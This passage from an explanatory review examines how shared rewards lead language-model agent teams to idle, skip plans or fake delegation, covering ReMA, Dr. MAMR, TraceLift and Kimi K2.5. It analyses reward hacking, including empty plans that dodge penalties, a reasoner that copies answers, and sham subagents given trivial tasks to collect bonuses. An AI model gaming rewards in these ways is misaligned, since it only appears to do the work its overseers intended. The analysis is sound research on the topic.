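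| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The WebArena row is less certain, because the paper's text gives a range of 65.6 to 69.1 per cent for the same measure.

Agents followed long plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more. Part of this decline comes from the all-or-nothing rule. If DeepSeek-V4 completed each step with the same probability, its rate of 36.7 per cent on four- and five-step plans would fall to about 23 per cent on six- and seven-step plans, close to the 21.4 per cent that Oota and colleagues observed. For Gemma 4, the same calculation gives 36 per cent, far above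 the observed 4.8 per cent, so something else must also have made longer plans harder for it to follow.

The checker is also imprecise. On 100 ALFWorld attempts, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.35, which suggests that even people who can see everything an agent did find it hard to judge whether it followed a plan.

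Giving agents a plan made little difference to their success. For DeepSeek-V4, the success rate rose from 44 to 48 per cent on ALFWorld and fell from 38 to 36 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. An executor that ran plans by splitting the task into subgoals raised these rates to 84 and 44 per cent. Another executor, which tried several plans and kept the best result, reached 92 per cent on ALFWorld, though it had extra attempts. Agents without a plan still trailed this second executor on ALFWorld by 12 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model, when they had three attempts and the same judge to pick the best.

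These results resemble the ignored messages, but they don't establish the same thing, because Oota and colleagues did not test whether giving an agent a different plan in an otherwise identical situation changed its actions. An agent can depart from a plan and still be influenced by it, or complete a plan's steps when it would have taken them anyway.

The results also don't show that outcome rewards caused the gap, because the study ran finished models and trained none of them. A plan written before the agent has seen the environment may be wrong, in which case abandoning it is sensible. In the ALFWorld tests, a language model's rating of a plan's quality had almost no relation to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. Testing whether outcome rewards widen the gap would require comparing the same model before and after training on them.

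### Rewarding reasoning that helps

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a planner on outcomes and compared it with one that was also rewarded for being useful. In their system, TraceLift, the planner reads a problem and writes out some reasoning. A second model, the executor, reads both and produces the final answer or program, which a checker marks right or wrong. The executor is frozen (training never changes it), so the planner has to write something the executor can already use, and the two can't develop a private code. But the executor can still succeed without the planner's help, and training on outcomes would then reward the planner for whatever it wrote.

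TraceLift therefore measures the help. The executor tries the problem three times with the reasoning and three times without it, and the uplift u is the difference between the two success rates. A separate reward model gives the reasoning a quality score q between 0 and 1, based on a dataset of sound reasoning and deliberately flawed variants. With V equal to 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, the planner's reward is

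0.5V + 0.5qu

Suppose the result is correct and q is 0.9. If the reasoning raises the executor's success rate from 1/3 to 1, u is 2/3 and the reward is 0.80. If the executor always succeeds without help, u is 0 and the reward is 0.50. If the reasoning lowers the success rate from 1 to 1/3, the reward is 0.20. An outcome reward would be 1 in all three cases. The uplift works like the intervention on messages, but it compares the reasoning only with its absence, and it measures success instead of any change in behaviour.

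When u is negative, the formula gives more reward to reasoning with a lower quality score. In the last example, harmful reasoning with a quality score of 0.3 would earn 0.40, twice as much as harmful reasoning with a score of 0.9. The uplift estimate is also very noisy. If the executor's true success rate is one half both with and without the reasoning, u should be 0, but with three attempts under each condition the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.41.

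Han and colleagues tested three small model families on four code and four mathematics benchmarks. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model and subject | Untrained planner | Outcome reward | TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 50.5 | 52.3 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 46.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B, code | 25.8 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 12.7 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
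| Qwen3-4B, code | 64.7 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 71.2 | 71.5 | 72.3 |

TraceLift did better than the outcome reward in every row, and the gain did not come from longer reasoning. Late in the training of Qwen2.5-7B, the planner's reasoning averaged 136 tokens (words or word fragments) with TraceLift and 166 with the outcome reward. On code, rewarding quality without the uplift gave 51.6 per cent, slightly worse than the outcome reward, so reasoning that the reward model scored highly did not necessarily help the executor.

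Most of the gains are small, and some may depend on the training method. The largest, 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, fell to 1.8 points when Han and colleagues trained all the parameters instead of only a small added set. Accuracy on code dropped from 54.9 to 53.2 per cent when they used five executor attempts instead of three, although more attempts should measure the uplift more accurately. They suggest that averaging over more attempts made the signal too conservative. The drop is about as large as several of the gains, so it could also be due to chance.

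A high uplift also doesn't show that the planner and executor divided the work as intended, because the planner could solve the whole problem and leave the executor to copy out the answer. The quality score for code penalises giving away the finished program, but the score for mathematics has no equivalent penalty. The TraceLift version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.2 per cent when it answered the mathematics problems by itself and 69.2 per cent when it passed its reasoning to the executor.

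## Idle teammates under a shared reward

A cooperative team can lose its intended structure because one member stops contributing. Under a shared reward, an idle member, which researchers call a lazy agent, earns as much as those that do the work.

### Why the weaker player stops shooting

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a two-player football team whose shared reward is the number of goals. One player becomes the better scorer. The other player's shots have much worse outcomes on average, so that player learns to avoid shooting.

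Suppose the stronger player scores from 30 per cent of shots and the weaker player from 10 per cent. When the weaker player has the ball, a pass is worth about 0.3 goals and a shot 0.1, so training makes the weaker player shoot less often. But the weaker player can improve only by shooting. The team is stuck in a local optimum if practice would make the weaker player a good scorer too, and two good scorers would score more goals than one. If practice would not help, passing is the best policy.

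Sunehag and colleagues observed this laziness in centralised training, where one learner chooses all the agents' actions. Once one agent has a useful policy, the other agent's exploration interferes with it and lowers the team reward, so training discourages that exploration.

The alternative is to let each agent learn independently from the team reward, treating its teammates as part of the environment. This causes a different problem, spurious reward. If an agent is turning on the spot when a teammate scores out of its sight, it receives the reward and raises its estimate of the value of turning. That estimate is wrong because turning had no effect. The football player's estimate, by contrast, is correct for the players' present skills but does harm by preventing practice. Spurious rewards become more common as the team grows because more of each agent's reward comes from what others did.

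### Splitting the team's value

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is to learn a separate value for each agent and add the values up:

Q(h₁, h₂, a₁, a₂) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

Here Q is the team's expected return, hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far, and aᵢ is its next action. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the error between their sum and the team reward. The reward doesn't identify which agent earned it, but each part depends only on its own agent's history, so the part that can best predict a reward tends to account for it.

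Suppose agent 2 is about to drop off an object for a team reward of 5, and no rewards follow. Agent 2's part of the summed value already predicts 5, and agent 1's part predicts 0. The sum is right, so the error is 0 and neither part changes. An independent learner in agent 1's place would compare its own prediction of 0 with the reward of 5 and raise its estimate for whatever it was doing. After training, each agent can act alone by choosing the action with the highest value in its own part, because this also maximises the sum.

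The group tested nine designs on seven two-player tasks in small mazes, with ten runs of each. Each agent saw only four squares ahead and two to either side. In Fetch, the team earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object and 5 when it brought the object back. The team did best when one agent returned while the other went out. In Checkers, one agent earned ten times as much as the other for eating an apple and lost ten times as much for eating a lemon. The team did best when the agent with the smaller rewards and penalties cleared a path through the lemons and left the apples to its teammate.

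Designs with value decomposition did much better than the independent learners and the ordinary centralised learner. In Fetch, each agent's part of the estimated value rose shortly before that agent picked up or dropped off an item, although the reward didn't depend on which agent did so.

In the single-corridor version of Fetch, one agent still became lazy when the two had separate networks. Sharing the network's weights prevented this, because whatever one agent learned, the other learned too. Adding a label for each agent's role let the pair learn the task perfectly. But shared weights caused problems in Checkers, where the two players' rewards differed greatly in size.

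A sum also cannot represent every task. Suppose either of two agents can deliver a box alone for a team reward of 1, and each agent that tries reduces the team's reward by 0.1. The team earns 0.9 if one agent tries, 0.8 if both do and 0 if neither does. If all four combinations of actions occur equally often in training, the closest sum gives 0.65 for one agent, 1.05 for both and 0.25 for neither. Both agents would therefore try, and the team would earn 0.1 less than if only one did.

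*Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes QMIX, a later method that replaces the sum with a learned function, which must never fall when one agent's value rises. QMIX can handle many more tasks, but not the box with its costs, because there each agent should try only if the other waits. A third method, QTRAN, relaxes the restriction, but Xu and colleagues note that several studies found its performance disappointing.

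### Credit for delivering a box

Other methods keep the team reward and calculate how much of it each agent deserves. The box shows how they differ, first without the costs. The reward is 1 if at least one agent makes the delivery and 0 otherwise.

A difference reward is the team reward minus the reward the team would have received without the agent. If both agents act, removing either one leaves the reward at 1, so each difference reward is 0 and neither agent receives credit for the team's reward.

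*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced COMA, which compares an agent's action with the agent's usual behaviour instead of its absence. The advantage for agent i is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

The first term is the expected team return for the actions that all the agents chose. The second is the average of that return over the actions a′ that agent i might have chosen, weighted by their probabilities, with the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ held fixed. If the other agent delivers the box, every action of agent i leads to a return of 1, so the advantage is 0. On a benchmark where agents control units in the video game StarCraft, COMA trained faster and reached better final performance than other methods of its type.

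An agent's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. The first agent to join adds 1, because it can deliver the box alone, and the second adds nothing. Each agent is first in half the orders, so each gets 1/2.

The table gives the credit for agents 1 and 2, assuming for COMA that each delivers half the time.

| Who delivers | Difference rewards | COMA advantages | Shapley shares |
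|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Only agent 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | −0.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |

If agent 1 always delivers, agent 2's difference reward and advantage are both zero whether or not it helps, which is accurate because its help changes nothing. Difference rewards and COMA both subtract a quantity that does not depend on the agent's own choice, so they rank its actions as the team reward does. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* explains that this independence is why the COMA baseline does not bias the gradient. The baseline makes the learning signal less noisy without changing which actions the signal favours.

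Shapley shares do give agent 2 a reason not to be idle, because it earns nothing by waiting and 1/2 by joining in. But they reward joining in even when it is wasteful. With the penalty of 0.1 per attempt, the team's reward falls from 0.9 to 0.8 if agent 2 duplicates agent 1's delivery, yet agent 2's Shapley share is 0.4, whereas its difference reward would be −0.1.

None of the three methods rewards a particular division of labour, because a credit method can only distribute the value that the team reward measures. Suppose the designer wants agent 1 to fetch boxes from the left shelf and agent 2 from the right. If the agents swap shelves and deliver just as many boxes, their credits stay the same. If one agent can empty both shelves in time, the Shapley credits still add up to the full reward even when the other agent does nothing.

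The same limit applies when researchers divide credit among one agent's successive actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that its redistribution leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so an optimal policy that skips the intended steps remains optimal. *CASI* (2026) assigns Shapley credit to a language model's retrieval actions and converts the credit into offsets that sum to zero.

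### A reasoner that stops reasoning

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained teams of two language-model agents on mathematics problems. A planner, which they call the meta-thinking agent, decides what to do next, and a reasoner carries out the calculations. In the multi-turn version, the two take turns until the planner ends the discussion, then the reasoner gives the final answer. They share weights and differ only in their instructions. The reward depends on the final answer and the format, not on which agent solved the problem.

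In one ReMA experiment, the planner could break the problem into parts, rewrite it or choose an action called EMPTY, which left the reasoner to solve it directly. A 1-billion-parameter planner soon chose EMPTY every time, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the penalties for badly formatted plans. This looks like a shortcut preference, because an empty plan avoided a penalty that a useful plan risked. An 8-billion-parameter planner learned to vary its choice with the difficulty of the problem. Some multi-turn ReMA teams also ended up giving empty replies after a few turns or repeating themselves endlessly, depending on the limits on turns and length.

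Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a less obvious failure, in which the reasoner left the work to the planner. In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the two Ls but missed the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank response, the planner ended the discussion, and the reasoner copied out 2,520. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

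The researchers measured how much each agent contributed by blocking the model's attention to one message and recalculating its predictions for the next. The KL divergence between the predictions with and without the block is the message's causal influence. A blank message or a copy of what the planner has already written should have little influence. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. The measure does not distinguish good influence from bad, since a misleading message can also change what comes next.

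This result surprised the researchers, who expected training to discourage useless messages because the agents take turns and each must continue from what the other wrote. Telling the planner not to calculate the answer and the reasoner never to return a blank narrowed but did not close the gap in influence.

The evidence that laziness reduced accuracy is much weaker. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy fell from 75.0 per cent before training to 74.4 per cent after. The difference is three problems, and each score has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. With the revised instructions, accuracy was 75.6 per cent.

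The two scores may not come from the multi-turn team. Wan and colleagues had earlier reported 75.00 for the untrained model answering alone and 74.40 for a trained team in which each agent spoke only once. The later paper's main comparison repeats their scores on all seven benchmarks for the untrained model and on four of the seven for the trained team. If the later paper reused those results, the reasoner becoming idle over many turns cannot have caused the drop from 75.0 to 74.4.

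Wan and colleagues reported that their one-turn team averaged 53.09 per cent over the seven benchmarks, against 50.48 for a single agent also trained with reinforcement learning. In the later comparison, the single agent did better, averaging 55.08 per cent against the team's 51.97. The two single agents were trained on different problems with different algorithms, so a team's advantage depends partly on how well its competitor was trained.

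### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang, Li and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training algorithm, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several attempts at the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward, and rescales the result. Attempts that did better than average get a positive advantage, and those that did worse get a negative one. ReMA applies an attempt's advantage to all its turns, then divides by the number of turns T so that long conversations do not dominate.

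Let Z be the update that a turn would produce before this division. The actual update is

g = Z / T

Now take two attempts that begin identically and earn the same final reward, a short one with T_S turns and a long one with T_L. The ratio of the sizes of their updates at a given turn is

|g_S| / |g_L| = (T_L / T_S) × (|Z_S| / |Z_L|)

By the theorem, the short attempt has the larger update unless Z for the long attempt is at least T_L/T_S times as large. If the two Z values are equal in size and the attempts take two and six turns, the short attempt's update is three times as large. Training therefore reinforces the short attempt more when both are correct. Attempts with blank or copied messages had fewer turns than other attempts in the first 20 steps of training.

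The paper adds that the bias favours short attempts even when both advantages are negative, because training penalises the shorter attempt less. This contradicts the theorem, since a larger update with a negative advantage penalises the attempt more. If the advantage is −1 and the rest of the update is equal, the two-turn attempt receives −1/2 and the six-turn attempt −1/6. The division therefore favours short attempts among correct ones and long attempts among wrong ones. The paper describes the same pattern in an earlier study of dividing by the number of tokens.

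These two effects can cancel. Suppose a two-turn and a six-turn route each succeed 70 per cent of the time. Before rescaling, a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. The average push on the short route is

(0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7) / 2 = 0

and the push on the long route is also 0. So with equal success rates, and ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, dividing by the number of turns does not favour either route on average. If one route succeeds more often, the division changes how fast training moves towards it, but not the direction. The theorem compares the sizes of individual updates and does not establish that the division causes laziness. The reward's indifference to who does the work, together with chance differences early in training, could be enough.

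### Paying for influence

The repaired system, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by the number of turns. It also adds a reward for causal influence, averaged over messages with nearly the same meaning so that the estimate depends less on wording. Finally, it lets the reasoner discard its earlier messages and restart its reasoning. A restart gets a bonus if discarding those messages makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and a penalty if it does the opposite.

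Unlike the three credit methods, the influence reward scores something besides the result. Two attempts with the same correct answer can receive different rewards if the reasoner mattered in only one of them. The researchers call the measure Shapley-inspired, but it averages over similar messages rather than possible teams.

The published formula for influence appears to have the wrong sign. It takes the log-probability of the next message without the earlier message and subtracts the log-probability with it. If removing a useful message lowers the next message's probability from 0.6 to 0.2, the formula gives ln 0.2 − ln 0.6, or about −1.1. Adding this to the advantage would penalize the useful message. Both agents' measured influence rose during training, so the code probably uses the opposite sign.

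The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. Accuracies in per cent, with averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, were:

| Model and test | Trained single agent | Untrained model | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, average | 45.70 | 30.63 | 42.62 | 48.07 |
| 7B, average | 55.08 | 50.24 | 51.97 | 58.43 |
| 14B, average | 58.05 | 55.41 | 57.24 | 62.49 |
| 14B, MATH500 | 80.60 | 78.40 | 79.20 | 80.40 |
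| 14B, GSM8K | 94.50 | 92.87 | 93.59 | 93.69 |

Dr. MAMR had the best average at every model size, but at 14 billion parameters the single agent still beat it on GSM8K and, by one problem, on MATH500. The averages also give small benchmarks as much weight as large ones. At 7 billion parameters, Dr. MAMR led the single agent by 3.35 points. Almost half of that lead came from four extra correct answers, one on the 30-problem AIME24 and three on the 40-problem AMC23.

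The researchers also removed each change in turn from the 7-billion-parameter system and tested the result on four of the benchmarks. The last column gives the average score, and the first two rows repeat earlier results for comparison.

| System | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | Olympiad Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained single agent | 16.67 | 55.00 | 64.60 | 48.60 | 46.2 |
| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 | 41.0 |
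| Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 | 50.0 |
| Division by turns restored | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 | 45.0 |
| No influence reward | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 | 43.6 |
| No restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 | 47.2 |

Without the influence reward, or with the division by turns restored, the team does worse than the single agent. So the division seems to matter in practice, even though the theorem does not show why. The test reports accuracy but not influence, so it is unclear whether each change helped by making the reasoner more active. The researchers also gave Dr. MAMR supervised training on examples of restarts, which they made by having GPT-4o insert faulty reasoning into sample conversations.

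Dr. MAMR also trained more stably than ReMA. ReMA's reward dropped to zero after about 150 steps with 7 billion parameters and collapsed after 20 steps with 3 billion, while Dr. MAMR trained without collapsing at both sizes.

The researchers tried a process reward model as another remedy, scoring every turn, and training collapsed within about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, but their formula suggests another explanation. It adds the score to the ratio of a turn's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, rather than to the advantage. GRPO stops reinforcing a turn once this ratio exceeds a limit, usually 1.2. A score of 0.9 would raise the ratio from 1 to 1.9, so a good turn in a correct attempt would get no reinforcement, while a good turn in a wrong attempt would still be made less likely. If the code matches the formula, the experiment provides little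 evidence about process rewards.

Wan and colleagues tried a consistency reward meant to make the planner give fuller guidance. The plans became more detailed, but the planner often included the final answer, and the reasoner began checking the planner's solution instead of carrying out a plan.

### Credit in larger language-model teams

Researchers have since adapted the older credit methods to language models. Zhang (2026) surveys this work in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and lists free-riding among the typical failures of a shared reward. Among the systems developed, SHARP gives each agent a Shapley share of the result, while Dr. MAS rescales the advantages separately for each agent to make training more stable. C3 estimates the contribution of single messages. According to *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution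 in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it replays conversations with a fixed continuation and leaves out one message at a time. C3 is the only one of the 84 works in Zhang's collection that explicitly estimates counterfactual credit for messages. Zhang also notes that SHARP assumes a fixed team, whereas some orchestrators create agents as they go.

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, compared a shared reward directly with Shapley credit. Teams of language-model agents searched a collection of documents for pairs of statements that contradict each other. The team's answer was the combined list of pairs. Recall is the share of the true contradictions that the team found, precision is the share of its reported pairs that were true, and F1 combines the two. After 40 training steps on the team's F1, the results on new problems were, in per cent:

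| Team and training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents, untrained | 6.2 | 33.3 | 10.5 |
| Four agents, shared reward | 8.3 | 15.3 | 10.9 |
| Four agents, Shapley credit | 9.2 | 58.4 | 15.9 |
| Eight agents, untrained | 13.0 | 33.9 | 19.5 |
| Eight agents, shared reward | 13.7 | 16.0 | 15.8 |
| Eight agents, Shapley credit | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.1 |

The shared reward made these agents careless instead of idle. They reported more pairs, and precision fell by more than half. The F1 score partly explains this. He and colleagues prove that adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's probability of being true is more than half the current F1. For the untrained team of four, that threshold is about 5 per cent, so reporting many doubtful claims raises the expected score.

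But the scoring rule cannot explain the result for eight agents, where training on F1 lowered F1 on new problems from 19.5 to 15.8. The rule scores the untrained team higher, so the drop points to poor credit assignment. Shapley credit assigns the penalty for a wrong claim to the agent that made it, and divides the credit for a true claim among all the agents that reported it, just as it divides the credit for the box. The calculation takes little compute here because a program can score the combined list of any group of agents without running them again.

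The full method also passes half of an agent's positive credit to the agents whose messages it cited, and keeps a quarter of the weight on the shared reward. The comparison therefore tests the whole method, not just the Shapley formula. It suggests that better credit assignment helps when the team reward already measures what the designer wants, which here is an accurate list.

Other experiments by He and colleagues suggest that a team needs all its members when each holds only some of the necessary facts. They compared teams with independent agents that used the same total number of tokens. On six benchmarks where every agent saw the whole problem, three existing team methods never beat a majority vote among the independent agents. On HiddenBench, each of four agents held only some of the facts needed for a decision. Teams that passed their facts on were right 95.9 per cent of the time,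 while there was about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the independent agents was right.

The mathematics problems in ReMA are of the first kind. Both agents see the whole problem and run on the same model, so the planner has what it needs to solve it alone. If the facts were split between them, an idle reasoner would leave the planner without information that the answer depends on, and the team would lose reward. Training could still fail to find the better arrangement, as it did for the football players, but that arrangement would now earn more reward.

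## Orchestrators that do not delegate, or only appear to

The planner and the reasoner in ReMA always worked as a pair. An orchestrator, by contrast, decides during each task whether to start any subagents and what work to give them. The intended division of labour can therefore disappear, either because the orchestrator never starts a subagent or because the subagents it starts contribute nothing.

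In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight language model that it had trained to avoid both failures. According to the launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the model can direct up to 100 subagents. The orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with its own instructions and another that assigns it a task. The subagent sends back a single message when it finishes. In the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi Team explains which failure each part of the training reward is meant to prevent.

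### A patch for each failure

The first failure is serial collapse, which the Kimi Team defines as a local optimum where the orchestrator does everything itself. The training algorithm helps explain this because, like GRPO, it compares several attempts at the same problem. If the orchestrator works alone in every attempt, the comparison contains no information about delegation. If it delegates in a few, it will probably do so badly at first, and training will make delegation even rarer.

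The Kimi Team therefore added a reward for starting subagents. But this reward invites a second failure, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the work in a meaningful way. Another term counters this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The full reward for an answer y to a task x is

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

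In parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), r_parallel rewards starting subagents, r_finish is the finish rate, and r_perf scores the outcome. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

The Kimi Team has not published the weights or the formulas for the two extra terms, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Let λ₁ be 0.4 and λ₂ be 0.5, and let r_parallel be the number of subagents divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. Early in training, the orchestrator succeeds 60 per cent of the time alone. It succeeds 50 per cent of the time when it splits the job among three subagents, which finish 90 per cent of their subtasks. It can also start ten subagents for show and do the work itself. The expected rewards are:

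| Behaviour | Outcome only | With reward for starting | With both extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Three useful subagents | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.07 |
| Ten subagents with impossible tasks | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten subagents with trivial tasks | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

With the reward for starting subagents, real delegation scores slightly higher than working alone, but starting ten useless subagents scores far higher than either. Adding the reward for finishing, r_finish, makes real delegation score higher than starting subagents that never finish. It does not prevent the orchestrator from gaining reward by assigning trivial tasks, such as repeating a word, which subagents always finish. The Kimi Team writes that r_finish guides the orchestrator towards "valid and effective decompositions", but a finished subtask is itself a proxy for a useful one. How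 easily an orchestrator could exploit this reward depends on how training determines that a subtask is finished, which the team does not explain.

Zhang describes r_parallel differently, as a reward for "genuine speedup over a serial baseline". Idle subagents produce no speed-up, so such a reward would not encourage creating them, and r_finish would be much less necessary. Moonshot's own formula labels the term an "instantiation reward", which fits the problem r_finish is meant to solve. The company's help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, refers more loosely to rewarding "true parallelism".

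### Why only the orchestrator learns

During this training, the subagents run on fixed, earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their messages as part of the environment, like the results of a web search. The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing them. One is credit assignment, since a subagent can make a mistake even when the final answer is correct, and a wrong answer does not mean that every subagent failed. The other is stability, because an orchestrator has trouble learning to use subagents that are also changing. To save computation, the team began with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

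The help page compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the subagents to players whose skills stay the same. Its conclusion that all credit and blame then clearly belong to the coach's decisions is too strong. If a job needs three subagents to succeed and each does so 90 per cent of the time, a faultless plan still fails 27 per cent of the time, and each failure counts against the orchestrator. Freezing the subagents makes this noise easier to average out, because their success rates on a given task stay the same from one attempt to the next, but it does not show which of the orchestrator's decisions was responsible for the outcome.

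Freezing the subagents also prevents them from learning to work better with the orchestrator. Of the systems in Zhang's survey, Puppeteer also trains only the orchestrator, WideSeek-R1 trains a lead agent and its parallel subagents together on broad information searches, and M-GRPO trains both levels but calculates a separate advantage for each. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run agents in parallel, but as of May 2026 neither company had disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning to train the agents to coordinate. It is therefore unclear whether either company has had to deal with serial collapse.

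### Critical steps

Delegation usually adds work, because somebody has to hand out the tasks and combine the results. A limit on the total number of steps would therefore favour an orchestrator that works alone. The Kimi Team instead limits critical steps, which approximate how long the job takes when subagents run at the same time. An attempt consists of stages t = 1, …, T. In each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents, and

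CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by subagent i. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts.

Suppose a job needs 12 steps of work. When the orchestrator delegates, it uses one step to start the subagents and another to combine their results.

| Plan | Critical steps | Total steps |
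|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator works alone | 12 | 12 |
| Three subagents take four steps each | (1 + 4) + 1 = 6 | 14 |
| One subagent takes 12 steps, nine are idle | (1 + 12) + 1 = 14 | 14 |

The real division of labour halves the critical steps, and the sham one is slower than working alone. An uneven division brings little benefit. If the three subagents take ten steps, one step and one step, there are 12 critical steps, the same as without subagents.

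However, the measure does not penalise useless subagents that run alongside useful ones. Adding seven idle subagents to the three busy ones leaves its value at 6. The limit on critical steps therefore does not discourage this kind of padding, although it does remove the advantage of a plan that consists only of padding.

The Kimi Team also chose training tasks that are hard to complete one step at a time within the limits. Some require searching many independent sources, and others involve several lines of reasoning, long documents or many file downloads. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. If a 12-step job has a limit of ten critical steps, an orchestrator that works alone runs out, while one that splits the job into halves run in parallel has four steps to spare. The outcome reward then favours delegation without any bonus for it.

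### What remains after the bonuses end

The Kimi Team reduces λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the two bonuses, to zero so that the final orchestrator optimises the outcome. Unlike potential-based shaping, these bonuses can change which policy is best, and keeping them would continue to reward subagents that do nothing useful. But removing them also removes the protection they gave to useful delegation.

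In the illustration, suppose that practice raises the success rate with three useful subagents from 50 to 80 per cent. Delegation now earns more outcome reward than working alone, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, so it should last. In this case the orchestrator had been stuck in a local optimum, and the bonuses moved it out. If practice raises the rate only to 55 per cent, working alone is still better, and further training will tend to bring back serial collapse. A step limit that the orchestrator cannot meet alone would prevent this, because its success rate without subagents would fall to zero. A limit it could meet alone would make no difference. If the two success rates were exactly equal, delegation might persist because the bonuses had already trained the orchestrator to delegate, but the outcome reward would not favour it.

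Zhang warns that serial collapse can return as the bonuses decay, and says that reducing them gradually prevents it. A slower reduction gives the orchestrator more time to practise delegating, but it cannot preserve delegation if working alone scores higher on the remaining reward. Zhang also notes that there is no theory of when or how fast to reduce the weights, and Moonshot has not published its schedule.

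Moonshot's training curves show average parallelism and accuracy rising together. Since the weights fall to zero during training, this suggests that delegation continued without them. But the curves do not show when the weights fell, and average parallelism does not distinguish busy subagents from idle ones. The curves also do not separate the effect of the outcome reward from that of the step limit.

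If the orchestrator went back to working alone after the bonuses ended, that would not necessarily be a loss for Moonshot, which wants good answers quickly and does not presume that parallel work is always better. But another designer might want separate subagents for a different reason, such as having one check the others' work. In that case, nothing would keep the checker in use without the bonuses unless the outcome reward or the step limit favored using it.

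### What the swarm achieved

The Kimi Team compared the swarm with K2.5 working as a single agent on three benchmarks. BrowseComp asks questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, WideSearch requires collecting many facts, and Moonshot designed its in-house benchmark to reward parallel work. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
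| WideSearch, item-level F1 | 72.8 | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm also reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose. Between targets of 30 and 70 per cent, the single agent's time increased from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. These figures measure waiting time, not total computation. According to the help page for a later version, a swarm task costs several times as much as an ordinary agent task.

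None of these results shows what the extra rewards contributed. Measuring their effect would require training otherwise identical orchestrators without r_parallel, without r_finish and without the limit on critical steps, and Moonshot has published no such ablation. It also has not reported how often serial collapse or spurious parallelism occurred in training, so we rely on the company's description for what each term fixes.

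The benchmark gains have other possible causes too. Each subagent has its own context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so a swarm can handle far more text than one agent. In the BrowseComp comparison, the single agent failed any task that overflowed its window. When it could discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9 per cent, which reduces the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The test settings also encouraged delegation. On BrowseComp the orchestrator could take only 15 steps, while each subagent could take 100, so an orchestrator working alone would have had little chance of completing a long search.

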